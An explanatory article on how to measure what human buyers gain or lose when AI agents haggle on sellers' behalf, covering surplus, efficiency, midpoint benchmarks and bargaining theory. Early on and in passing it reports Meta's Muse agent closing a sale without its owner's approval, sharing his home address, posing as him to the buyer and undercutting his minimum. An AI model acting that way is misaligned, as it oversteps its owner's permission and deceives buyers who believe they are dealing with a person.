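# Measuring how human buyers fare in deals struck by AI sellers

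## What it means for a buyer to do well in a haggled sale

An AI seller is a software agent that negotiates a sale for a person or a firm. Most current ones run on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The agent answers questions about the goods, makes and rejects offers, and in some set-ups closes the deal without checking with its owner. The buyer is often a person who wants to get a keyboard or a dress for less.

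These agents already deal with human buyers. People who sell used goods on Facebook Marketplace can let Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026, handle their messages. Some web shops use Nibble, a haggling chatbot. Its British maker had sold it to more than 200 merchants by July 2024, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (2024). In China, thousands of individual sellers have tried the bargaining agent that Kong, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *FishBargain*.

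The people who build and buy such agents mostly want to know whether the agents make sales. According to RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* (2023), Nibble's pitch to merchants was that a larger share of visitors would buy, orders would be larger and shoppers would have some fun. Kong and colleagues score their agent by how many turns it needs, how often it closes a deal and how far the price is above the seller's minimum. None of these measures includes how much the goods were worth to the buyer.

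Such figures would miss what went wrong in a sale in Toronto in late September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle his Marketplace messages. The Los Angeles Times recounts in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that the agent agreed to sell a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer wrote that he had arrived, answered "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it. He had given the agent a standing permission and assumed that it would still ask him before accepting an offer. The Turkish broadcaster NTV reports in *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026) that the buyer came with his wife and daughter, waited about twenty minutes and left, and that he believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. A count of agreed deals would include this one, even though the buyer went home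 without the keyboard.

### The prices in a bargain

In a simple sale, a woman lists a used bicycle at $200 but would accept as little as $100. A man who would pay at most $180 writes to her, and after some haggling they settle on $165.

The $200 is the listing price, where the haggling starts. It does little to bind the buyer or the seller, and the seller may not have chosen it herself, because Meta (2026) offers Marketplace sellers a tool that drafts the listing and suggests a price based on similar items in the area.

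The $100 and the $180 are reservation prices. A seller's reservation price is the least she would accept, and a buyer's is the most he would pay. Each side normally keeps its figure secret. Retailers do the same with their chatbots. Digital Commerce 360 reports that the retailer Industry West let Nibble offer discounts up to a limit that varied by product, and would not reveal how large the limit was. But an agent does not always keep to its owner's limit. The Los Angeles Times reports that Muse seemingly suggested Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another of his items, and that Meta acknowledged the error.

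A target price is the price a negotiator hopes for, and people routinely settle for worse. Suppose the man hoped to get the bicycle for $120. At $165 he has missed his target by $45 but paid less than his reservation price. A researcher who mistook the $120 for his reservation price would record a $45 loss on a purchase that left him better off. This mistake is easy to make because a target is often the only number a negotiator has written down.

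The bargaining zone is the range between the two reservation prices, here $100 to $180. Both people would prefer any price in that range to no deal. If the man would pay no more than $90, there would be no zone, and the sensible outcome would be an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal. An impasse can therefore be either a failure or the right result, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the chat log alone.

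What each person gains from the deal is their surplus. For the buyer it is what the item is worth to him minus the price he pays; for the seller it is the price minus her reservation price:

- buyer surplus = $180 − $165 = $15
- seller surplus = $165 − $100 = $65
- joint surplus = $15 + $65 = $80

The joint surplus is $80 at any price in the zone, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The price only determines how they split it. If they don't reach a deal, the joint surplus is zero. When an AI does the selling, the seller's $65 still goes to the person or firm it represents. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) point out in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that many commercial bargaining agents act on behalf of someone else.

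In this arithmetic, $180 is both what the bicycle is worth to the man and the most he would pay. That holds if his outside option, the best thing he can do if this negotiation fails, is to keep his money. If someone else is selling an identical bicycle at a firm $170, the bicycle is still worth $180 to him, but he will now refuse any price above $170. If he pays $165, his surplus is still $15, but he could have had $10 of that by buying the other bicycle, so haggling gained him $5.

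Laboratory games usually leave out the buyer's option to shop elsewhere. In the game Fu and colleagues ran, two players take turns making offers to divide 100 points, and both get nothing if the last offer fails. This makes the outcome easy to score, but a player who walks away loses far more than a buyer who can open the next listing.

### One profit, several buyers

Suppose a researcher knows everything about the seller and nothing about the buyer. The bicycle sold for $165, and the seller made $65. Was it a good deal for both the buyer and the seller?

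| What the bicycle is worth to the buyer | Price | Seller surplus | Buyer surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $165 | $65 | $135 | $200 |
| $180 | $165 | $65 | $15 | $80 |
| $150 | $165 | $65 | −$15 | $50 |

The buyer who valued the bicycle at $300 gained about twice as much as the seller. The one who valued it at $150 would have been better off not buying it. The seller's gain is the same in all three cases, and so is the score that Kong and colleagues would give. Their score is the deal price minus the seller's minimum, divided by the listing price minus the seller's minimum. For the bicycle, that is 65/100, or 0.65.

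People sometimes pay $165 for something worth $150 to them because they misjudge what they are buying or because somebody hurries them. Human salespeople often remind buyers that an item may sell out soon, and FishBargain can do the same. The reminder may even be true. But a buyer who gives in to it and regrets the purchase has lost $15. He would have been better off if the AI seller had failed to close the sale, though that would have lowered its success rate. At a lower price, the trade would have been good for both sides, since each would have gained $25 at $125.

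A rise in the seller's profit also doesn't show whether buyers are losing, because buyers can lose or gain when it goes up. If a better negotiator had sold the bicycle for $175 instead of $165 to the man with the $180 limit, the seller's surplus would have risen by $10 and his would have fallen by the same amount. But if the seller has two such bicycles and has been losing the second sale because she is asleep when people write, an agent that replies at once could sell both at $140. Her surplus would rise from $65 to $80, and the buyers' total would rise from $15 to $80.

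Kong and colleagues justify their agent partly on grounds of this second kind, since individual sellers often do not answer in time and the sale falls through. This is a fair argument for AI sellers, and it means that a profitable one is not necessarily gaining at its customers' expense. Researchers can only find out whether it is by measuring how buyers fare.

Most buyers can get a lower price even when buyers as a group lose. Dubé and Misra (2023), cited in Xie's *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), studied personalised pricing, where a firm quotes each customer a different price without haggling. They estimated that, compared with the best single price for everyone, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent and cut customers' total surplus by 23 per cent. More than 60 per cent of customers got a lower price, but the rest lost more in total than this majority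 gained. Counting only how many people paid less would have missed the overall loss. Haggling also leads to different prices for different people, so a claim that most buyers got a discount does not show that buyers as a group did well.

### Three families of measure

Researchers can use three kinds of measure to judge how the buyer fared. Each suits a different question and requires different information.

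Money measures show how much better off the deal left the buyer, which for the bicycle is $15. They are the most direct of the three kinds of measure and the hardest to obtain, because they require the buyer's valuation, here $180, which ordinary sales records don't contain. A researcher has to assign the buyer a valuation, ask him for one or infer it from what he does.

A second family compares the deal with a benchmark, so a buyer does badly by paying more than some reference price or taking less than some reference share. An even split of the $80 would put the bicycle at $140, so the man paid $25 more than that benchmark. Other benchmarks include what similar bicycles sell for and what the last customer paid, and some of them do not require anyone's private valuation. Choosing one is difficult. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* describes a shopper at the fashion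 retailer Oh Polly who bought a dress through Nibble for £76. She saved £99 on the original price of £175, but £12 on the sale price of £88. One person who watched her video concluded that the dress should never have cost so much to begin with.

The third approach is to ask the buyer. Negotiation researchers use the term subjective value for how a negotiator feels afterwards about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship, and they measure it with a standard questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI). They can also ask later whether the buyer regrets the purchase. A buyer's satisfaction need not match his financial gain. The man with the $180 limit may be delighted to have knocked $35 off the listing price because he doesn't know the seller would have taken $100. The buyer who gained $135 may feel cheated once he learns how low the seller would have gone.

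It may also matter whether the buyer thinks he is dealing with a person or an AI. Fu and colleagues cite a study of job negotiations by Sondern and colleagues (2025), in which participants expected less trust and lower subjective value from an AI counterpart than from a human one. Those participants were responding to a written scenario, so the study cannot show how they would have felt after a real negotiation. It is even weaker evidence of how a buyer feels when, like the man outside Robb's building, he never learns that software wrote the messages.

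Such feelings are part of the result, along with the money, and can affect later purchases. Xie also reports a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm then discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8 per cent fewer orders over the following 28 months. The discount had not changed what they had paid or what they owned, but they had learned that other people were paying less.

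### When the buyer sends an agent too

A buyer may also leave the haggling to software instead of writing his own messages. Meta described Muse in its own materials as doing this for buyers too, messaging sellers to talk their prices down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*. In Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents bought and sold for 69 employees in a small classified market. The participants rated the fairness of their deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), as Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports.

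Surplus still measures what a buyer gains or loses when an agent represents him. But the agent acts on its own estimate of what the item is worth to him, and that estimate may be wrong. In Xie's analysis of sales where both sides delegate, two agents instructed to share the surplus evenly may still fail to agree, because each applies the instruction to a different estimate. Suppose both agents in the bicycle sale know that the seller's limit is $100. The seller's agent believes the bicycle is worth $220 to the buyer, so it asks for the midpoint, $160. The buyer's agent puts the value at $180 and will go no higher than $140. They reach no deal, even though both follow a fairness rule and a sale would produce a joint surplus of $80.

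Questionnaires are also less informative when an agent haggles for the buyer. The buyer can say whether he likes the price, but he can't describe a conversation he took no part in. The seller's agent also had no chance to flatter him, hurry him or wear him down. A buyer who haggles for himself is exposed to all of that, so good results for represented buyers are weak evidence of how he would fare.

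## Buyer surplus and joint surplus

Whether a buyer haggles himself or sends an agent, the surpluses follow from three numbers: his valuation v, the price p and the seller's reservation price c. Economists call c her cost, even if she is only clearing out her garage. When the two make a deal:

- buyer surplus = v − p
- seller surplus = p − c
- joint surplus = (v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

When they don't, all three are zero.

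The price cancels out of the joint surplus, so the bicycle sale creates $80 at any price between $100 and $180. If an AI seller talks the buyer up to $179.20, it takes 99 per cent of the gain and leaves him 80 cents. An agent that settled at $140 would leave him $40, but a test that ranks agents by joint surplus would score the two equally. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, use the same formulas to score language models that haggle with each other. They note that the joint figure does not depend on the price, and they add a separate measure of how far the price favours one side.

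Joint surplus is more informative when the parties negotiate more than the price. Suppose the seller could deliver the bicycle at a cost of $10 in petrol and time, and delivery is worth $30 to the man, who has no car. A sale with delivery creates $100 of joint surplus, $20 more than a sale with collection. Joint surplus therefore distinguishes an agent that asks whether the buyer can collect from one that only repeats its price.

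| Deal | Price | Buyer surplus | Seller surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer collects | $165 | $15 | $65 | $80 |
| Seller delivers | $180 | $30 | $70 | $100 |
| Seller delivers | $205 | $5 | $95 | $100 |

At $180 with delivery, both people do better than in the plain sale. At $205 with delivery, the joint surplus is the same, but the buyer is $10 worse off than if he had collected the bicycle for $165. Joint surplus shows whether the pair found the useful extra, but researchers still need v − p to see who benefited.

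Extras can also waste money. If delivery cost the seller $30 and saved the man only $10 of trouble, an agent that persuaded them to include it would reduce their joint surplus by $20. A poorly chosen quantity can also reduce joint surplus. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had pairs of models settle a quantity as well as a payment, so a pair could reach a deal with less joint surplus than the best one available.

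### Efficiency

The available surplus varies from good to good, so researchers who want to compare agents over many sales divide the joint surplus the parties achieved by the largest possible surplus. Economists call this ratio efficiency. Deng and colleagues divide the total surplus achieved across all negotiations by the total of the largest possible surpluses. The largest possible surplus in a negotiation is v − c, or zero if v is below c.

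Suppose three buyers enquire about three identical bicycles, and the seller would accept $100 for each. A bicycle is worth $300 to the first buyer, $180 to the second and $110 to the third, so the best attainable total is $200 + $80 + $10 = $290. An agent that loses only the $110 buyer scores 280/290, or 97 per cent, while one that loses only the $300 buyer scores 90/290, or 31 per cent, even though both close two deals out of three. A fourth buyer who would pay no more than $90 adds nothing to the best attainable total, and selling to him would lower an agent's score.

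The best attainable total is harder to calculate when there are several goods. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, ran a game in which three players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. A computer program finds the allocation with the highest total value that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. The best attainable surplus is that total minus the value of the players' starting chips. With three colours, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of this surplus and groups of language models up to 62 per cent. People played only against people, so these figures do not show how a person would fare against a model.

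Efficiency also depends on whether the measure deducts for time. Liang and Xu's agents reached 95.4 per cent of the maximum surplus before any deduction for waiting, and delay then reduced it by 21 to 34 per cent. Buyer surplus, v − p, likewise leaves out the two hours a buyer might spend haggling to gain $15.

### How many lost deals to expect

Even two perfect negotiators would usually fall short of 100 per cent. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for one buyer and one seller who each know their own limit, but know only the range of the other's possible limits and how likely each is. The two ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure that a deal makes sense. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever v is above c and no sale whenever v is below c. The proof assumes that both sides act in their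 own interests, that either can stay out if they expect to lose, and that no outsider puts in money.

Buyers and sellers can get a worse price by being honest about their limits. A buyer who would pay up to $180 gets a better price if he haggles as if his limit were $150, and he will do so as long as the better price makes up for the risk of losing the bicycle. The seller has the same reason to pretend that she needs more than $100. When both exaggerate, some pairs fail to trade even though there was a price both would have accepted.

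Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a procedure simple enough to show the size of the loss. Each side submits one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is higher than the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise the seller keeps the bicycle. Suppose that v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $200, and that neither has any bearing on the other. The procedure then has an equilibrium, a pair of rules that neither side could improve on by changing its own rule alone:

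- seller's offer = 2/3 × c + $50
- buyer's offer = 2/3 × v + $16.67

The woman, whose limit is $100, asks for $116.67. The man with the $180 limit offers $136.67, and they trade at $126.67. If the bicycle were worth only $140 to him, he would offer $110 and there would be no deal, although a sale would have created $40 of joint surplus. Under these rules a pair trades only if v exceeds c by at least $50, a quarter of the range.

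To find the cost of this, let d be the gap v − c as a fraction of $200. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a positive gap d is 1 − d. Then:

- ideal gain = ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6
- gain in the equilibrium = ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64
- efficiency = 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32, or about 84 per cent

The average meeting yields $28.13, instead of the $33.33 it would yield if every worthwhile deal closed. These pairs miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16 per cent of the money, because the deals they miss are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case. A researcher therefore cannot conclude that an AI seller haggles badly just because it loses four worthwhile sales in ten.

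This defence fails when everyone knows that a deal would benefit both sides. If every buyer in an experiment values the item above $150 and every seller would accept $100, a fixed price of $125 would produce a sale every time, so a failed negotiation is somebody's mistake. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much money he has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops this assumption and finds that trade can then be fully efficient. The assumption does little harm when the item is a used bicycle, but it might when the item is a house.

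In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people who could only submit numbers bid roughly as this equilibrium predicts and captured a large part of the gains. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that pairs who talked beforehand, especially face to face, did better than the equilibrium because they used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both valuations. A sale by chat can therefore capture more than 27/32 of the possible gains. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) chose values for which full efficiency was possible in theory and let some pairs talk face to face first. Those pairs did better than pairs who couldn't talk, but some still lost worthwhile deals because one of them had misstated a value or a cost.

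The best benchmark for ordinary online haggling is *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024), which covers 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products from 2012 and 2013. For one popular phone, 27.6 per cent of negotiations ended in a sale, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8 per cent. At least 46 per cent of the negotiations that could have benefited both sides therefore failed (1 − 0.276/0.508). For the median product, the figure was at least 37 per cent. Some of these failures will have done the buyer little harm, since he could try another seller of the same product.

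The communication channel also affects whether bargaining succeeds. In May 2016 eBay Germany began to let people attach a message to a price offer on its desktop site, but not on its mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues, in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, used this difference to estimate that messages cut the rate of breakdown by 14 per cent among those who used them. If an AI seller can chat and the human sellers in a comparison can only send numbers, some of the AI's advantage may come from being able to chat.

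### Counting the talks that fail

Sales records rarely include buyers who leave without a deal, and omitting them can make a stubborn agent look generous. Suppose two agents sell bicycles for an owner who would accept as little as $100, to buyers who would each pay up to $180.

| Agent | Buyer surplus per closed deal | Buyer surplus per encounter | Seller surplus per encounter | Joint surplus per encounter |
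|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 90% of talks at $150 | $30 | $27 | $45 | $72 |
| Closes 40% of talks at $120 | $60 | $24 | $8 | $32 |

The average buyer does slightly better with the agent that charges $150 than with the one that charges $120, because six in ten of the $120 agent's buyers make no deal and so get zero surplus. Among closed deals alone, the $120 agent's buyers get twice as much surplus.

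A failed talk counts as zero because the buyer keeps his money and is no worse off than before. But if he can buy an identical bicycle elsewhere for $170, he still gets a surplus of $10 when the talk fails. Including that $10, buyers average a surplus of $28 with the agent that charges $150 and $30 with the one that charges $120, which reverses the ranking. The two agents tie when the alternative gives the buyer a surplus of $6. A study that compares agents with very different closing rates therefore needs some information about what buyers do after a failed talk.

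A surplus of zero overstates how well some buyers fared. For example, one man made a wasted trip to collect a keyboard that Meta's agent had promised him.

Average surplus over closed deals also misleads when buyers value the item differently. Suppose three buyers value a bicycle at $300, $180 and $150. An agent that holds out for $170 sells to the first two, whose average surplus is $70. An agent that asks $140 sells to all three, and the average is again $70, because the first two buyers each gain $30 more but the third gains only $10. If the average includes every encounter, with no sale counted as zero surplus, it is $47 for the first agent and $70 for the second.

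### Finding out what the item is worth to the buyer

All of this assumes that the researcher knows v, and the surest way to know it is to set it. In an experiment with induced values, the experimenter might promise to pay a participant $18 for a token at the end. If he buys the token from the seller for $16.50, he earns $1.50. Qian and colleagues used this method with their chips. They recruited 216 people in the United States, drew most of the chip values at random between $0.10 and $1.00, and paid each person a bonus equal to the gain from one of two games. Because people and models faced the same valuations, the researchers could attribute differences in the results to the negotiators.

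The weakness of induced values is that the buyer knows v to the cent. Shoppers are often unsure how much they want a used bicycle, and a seller can influence their judgment, for better or worse. Experiments with induced values remove that uncertainty, so they tend to understate how much sales talk affects buyers. The payment rule can also weaken incentives. Qian and colleagues never let a bonus fall below zero, so a player who was already losing had little reason to avoid a worse trade.

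For real goods, economists often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The buyer names the most he would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the buyer's figure, he buys at that price; otherwise, he cannot buy. His figure determines whether he buys but not what he pays, so he does best to name his true limit. If the man with the $180 limit names $150 and the draw is $160, he misses a purchase that would have left him $20 better off. If he names $200 and the draw is $190, he has to pay $10 more than the bicycle is worth to him.

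The procedure works only on people who follow this reasoning. A buyer who thinks the question is the start of a negotiation will name a low figure, which will make his surplus look too small. A buyer who knows about the identical bicycle for $170 will name $170 even if he would get $180 worth of use from it, so his answer is the most he would pay given his alternatives. The procedure also sells him the bicycle, which leaves nothing to negotiate. An experimenter can solve this by having the buyer go through both the procedure and the negotiation, then tossing a coin to decide which one counts.

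Asking the buyer for his maximum is cheaper. When no money depends on the answer, people tend to name too high a figure. A buyer who suspects that the seller will see his answer has a reason to name too low a figure, and he may also give his target price instead of his limit. Deng and colleagues saw a similar confusion in language models, which sometimes treated the limit in their instructions as a target. Longer instructions mostly prevented this. Asking after the sale introduces another bias, since a buyer who has just paid $165 for a bicycle may not like to admit that it was worth $150 to him.

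Using the market price as the buyer's valuation requires no information from the buyer, but it gives every buyer the same valuation. If similar bicycles sell for $170, anyone who pays $165 appears to be $5 better off, whether the bicycle is worth $300 or $150 to them. The $5 is only a saving relative to the market price. Freyberger and Larsen had an average fixed price for each product but used it only to put the products on a common scale.

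Freyberger and Larsen infer v, the buyer's valuation, from what buyers did. A buyer who offers $130 but walks away from $190 presumably values the item at between $130 and $190. These limits can be far apart. In the failed talks on eBay, the buyer's highest offer averaged 64 per cent of the list price and the seller's lowest averaged 98 per cent. For a bicycle listed at $200, that would put v between $128 and $196, which is too wide a range to tell whether $165 would have been a good price. Freyberger and Larsen narrow the range with further assumptions, such as that buyers who make higher offers tend to have higher valuations.

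A more serious drawback for judging AI sellers is that this method assumes nobody accepts a price above what the item is worth to him. Under that assumption, a buyer can never lose from a completed sale, whatever the agent said to close it.

### When sales talk changes the valuation

Freyberger and Larsen also assume that buyers know v before the talks begin and that it stays the same throughout. They acknowledge that this can fail, and cite laboratory experiments by Desai and Jindal (2024) in which it did. An AI seller that answers questions and praises the goods has many opportunities to change v.

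Suppose the bicycle is worth $180 to the man when he first writes. The agent describes the ride along the river on a summer evening, his valuation rises to $220, and he pays $190. He has lost $10 by his earlier valuation and gained $30 by his later one. If a researcher always uses the later figure, an agent can raise its buyers' measured surplus by exciting them. If she always uses the earlier one, a seller who explains the goods well gets no credit for it.

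Behavioural welfare economics deals with people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel rank option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is also available, however the options are presented. If the person's choices conflict, they leave A and B unranked unless there is a good reason to disregard some of those choices, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

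At a price of $170, the man would have bought the bicycle both before and after the chat, so he gained between $10 and $50. At $190 he would have refused before the chat and accepted after it, so the sale stays unranked and his surplus lies between −$10 and $30. What the agent told him may determine which valuation to use. If he learned, truthfully, that the frame is his size and the brakes are new, he lacked these facts when he made his earlier valuation, and he gained $30. If the agent invented a rival buyer and he raised his figure in a panic, a study should use the earlier valuation, by which he lost $10. The river ride is a harder case because it involved neither new facts about the bicycle nor a lie. In such cases a study should report both figures.

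With this approach, somebody still has to judge which choices to disregard, and a seller can claim that everything the agent wrote was useful information. It also requires a valuation from before the first message, and a buyer who has just named a limit may haggle differently. Researchers can avoid that by asking a random half of the buyers before the chat and the other half after it, but they then learn only how far the agent moved valuations on average, not how far it moved any one buyer's.

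### When the item is not as described

Misdescription is easier to settle in principle, because there is a fact to check. Suppose the man pays $165 for a bicycle that he believes has a sound frame, but the frame is cracked. The bicycle would be worth $180 to him with a sound frame, but is worth $130 with a cracked one. His surplus should be calculated with v = $130, the value of the bicycle he received.

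| Bicycle | Value to the buyer | Buyer surplus | Seller surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $180 | $15 | $65 | $80 |
| As received | $130 | −$35 | $65 | $30 |

His apparent gain of $15 is actually a loss of $35. The joint surplus stays positive after the correction because the cracked bicycle is still worth more to him than to the seller. If the seller had disclosed the crack and they had agreed on $115, each would have gained $15. A researcher who corrected v but reported only the joint surplus would count the trade as worthwhile and miss the buyer's loss.

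Most methods for finding v fail here if the researcher applies them before the buyer discovers the crack. A stated maximum, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure and the buyer's offers in the chat all give the value of the bicycle he thinks he is buying, and market prices for sound bicycles have the same problem. With induced values, an experimenter can reproduce the problem with a token that pays $18 if it is sound and $13 if it is faulty, and tell only the seller's side which it is. The experimenter then knows exactly how much the buyer loses from a false description. Outside the laboratory, someone has to inspect the goods or ask the buyer again after he has ridden the bicycle.

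The man loses $35 whether the AI seller made up the claim that the frame was sound, repeated its owner's mistake or copied the claim from a listing written by another program. If he can return the bicycle for a full refund, he loses only the trouble of sending it back. The refund also cancels the seller's $65 gain, so a study that stops at the sale would be wrong about both of them.

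## Distance from a fair split

A positive buyer surplus shows that the buyer gained something, but he may still have received only a sliver of what there was to gain. Researchers check this by comparing the price with a fair-split benchmark, usually the midpoint of the bargaining zone. If m is the benchmark price, then:

- signed distance = (p − m) / (v − c)

For the bicycle, whose midpoint is $140:

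- signed distance = ($165 − $140) / ($180 − $100) = 25/80 = 0.31

The price is above the midpoint by 0.31 of the zone's width, which favours the seller. A negative distance would favour the buyer. The distance is −0.5 at the seller's limit and 0.5 at the buyer's, and anything above 0.5 means that the buyer paid more than the item was worth to him. The man who valued the bicycle at $150 and paid $165 has a distance of 0.8.

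Deng and colleagues call this measure the normalised price bias and the midpoint the fair price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a similar measure, the seller's surplus minus the buyer's. For the bicycle, that is $65 − $15 = $50, or 0.63 of the zone. On a closed deal, this difference is always twice the signed distance from the midpoint, so anyone comparing the two studies has to halve it.

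Because the distance is divided by v − c, very different amounts of money can get the same score. If the bicycle were worth only $104 to the buyer, a price of $103 would be $1 above the midpoint and score 0.25. A car sold for $1,000 above the midpoint of a $4,000 zone would also score 0.25. A study should therefore report the distance in money as well.

If the buyer values the item below the seller's limit, the signed distance has the wrong sign. Suppose a man who values the bicycle at $90 pays $105. He has lost $15, but his signed distance is (105 − 95)/(90 − 100) = −1, which would normally mean that the buyer did very well. The models that Deng and colleagues tested made a sale in about 5 per cent of the talks in which no worthwhile deal existed. The researchers left those sales out of their average prices, which is sensible as long as a study counts them somewhere else.

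The formula also needs both limits. Researchers who lack them sometimes use the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target instead. For the bicycle, that midpoint is $160, which makes a price of $165 look like a nearly even split.

### Buyers who cancel each other out

Suppose three agents each sell two bicycles, and every sale has the same zone, from $100 to $180. Absolute distance is signed distance without its sign.

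| Agent | Prices | Average signed distance | Average absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $140 and $140 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | $110 and $170 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Third | $165 and $165 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The signed average rates the first two agents as equally fair, even though the second charged one buyer $30 too much and another $30 too little. The absolute average distinguishes them, which matters because one buyer's saving doesn't help the other. But it doesn't show whether buyers paid too much or too little. An agent that sold both bicycles at $115 would match the third agent's 0.31, even though the buyers paying $115 got a bargain.

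The signed and absolute averages together let a researcher separate overcharging from undercharging. The average overcharge per buyer is half the sum of the two averages, and the average undercharge is half of what remains after subtracting the signed average from the absolute one. For the second agent, the overcharge and undercharge are each 0.19 of the zone, or $15 per buyer. For the third agent, the overcharge is 0.31 of the zone and the undercharge is zero.

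Deng and colleagues report an average bias of 8.7 per cent for talks between two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a long-outdated Google model. They conclude that neither side could take significant advantage of the other. The average alone doesn't support that conclusion, because positive and negative values of their measure can cancel out. If half the buyers had paid almost their full limit, with a distance of 0.45, and the other half had a distance of −0.276, the average would still be 8.7 per cent.

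Neither average includes failed talks, because they produce no price. Both can therefore make a stubborn agent look better than it is, just as average surplus over closed deals can. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for instance, calculate their distances for closed deals only.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The usual argument for the midpoint comes from the mathematician John Nash. In 1950 he set out conditions that an agreement between two rational people should meet:

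- No other deal would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- The units in which each of them measures satisfaction make no difference.
- If a deal they would not have chosen becomes unavailable, they still choose the same deal.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all of these conditions. The rule is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains, with each gain measured from what that person would have without a deal. For the bicycle, the product at a price of p is (180 − p) × (p − 100). At $165 it is 15 × 65 = 975, and it peaks at $140, where it is 40 × 40 = 1,600.

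In a sale this simple, the first two conditions are enough to determine the fair split. The buyer and seller can divide the $80 however they like, and neither gains anything if they fail to agree. Their positions are identical, so each should gain $40.

This assumes that every extra dollar matters equally to the buyer and the seller. Suppose instead that the buyer's satisfaction grows with the square root of his gain, so that gaining $20 pleases him half as much as gaining $80. The product is then √(180 − p) × (p − 100), which peaks at $153.33. The buyer pays $13.33 more because the first dollars he gains matter so much to him. This may reasonably predict how a buyer who is short of money will bargain, but it is an odd reason to call the higher price fair.

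### When Kalai and Smorodinsky's answer differs

Nash's last condition, about unavailable deals, is the most disputed. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replace it with a requirement that a person should not lose out when the range of possible deals improves for them. Their four axioms also lead to a single solution, in which both people get the same fraction of the largest gain that each could have hoped for.

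In the bicycle sale, the largest possible gain is $80 for either side, so the rule gives $140 again. The two solutions give different prices when something limits the most that one side can gain. If the marketplace forbids prices above $160 for used bicycles, the seller can gain at most $60, while the buyer can still gain $80. Nash's price stays at $140, because the cap rules out only deals that the pair would not have chosen anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky's price drops to $134.29, where each side gets 57 per cent of its largest possible gain.

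The solutions also differ when money matters differently to the two people. For the buyer with square-root satisfaction, Kalai and Smorodinsky's price is $149.44, about $4 below Nash's. Researchers studying plain haggling over price, with no caps and gains counted in dollars, don't need to choose between the two.

### A split based on patience

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived a price from the process of haggling. In his model, the seller and the buyer take turns making offers, with no final round, and each knows the other's limit. Both value a gain less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now.

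Let x be the share of the $80 that the seller gets when it is her turn to make an offer, and y the share the buyer gets when it is his. She offers him just enough to make it pointless to wait for his turn, and he does the same to her. If δs is her discount factor and δb is his:

- x = 1 − δb × y
- y = 1 − δs × x
- so x = (1 − δb) / (1 − δs × δb)

Suppose the seller moves first, her discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8. Then x = 0.2/0.28 = 0.714, and the price is $100 + 0.714 × $80 = $157.14. The buyer gains $22.86 by accepting. If he refuses, he can get her to agree to $151.43 in the next round and gain $28.57. But a gain one round later is worth only 80 per cent as much to him, or $22.86, so he has no reason to wait.

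The seller gets a price above the midpoint because she is more patient than the buyer and moves first. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, the price would be $142.11. As both become perfectly patient, the price approaches $140, the Nash price.

An AI seller doesn't get bored or have other things to do, and its owner can decide how patiently it bargains. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with each other, the stated discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. They point out that a firm can instruct its agent to bargain as if it were more patient than the firm is. If the bicycle seller's agent bargained with a discount factor of 0.99, Rubinstein's price would rise to $176.92 and leave the buyer $3.08. Liang and Xu's models were told both discount factors, so a person who doesn't know the agent's settings may not give way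 as readily.

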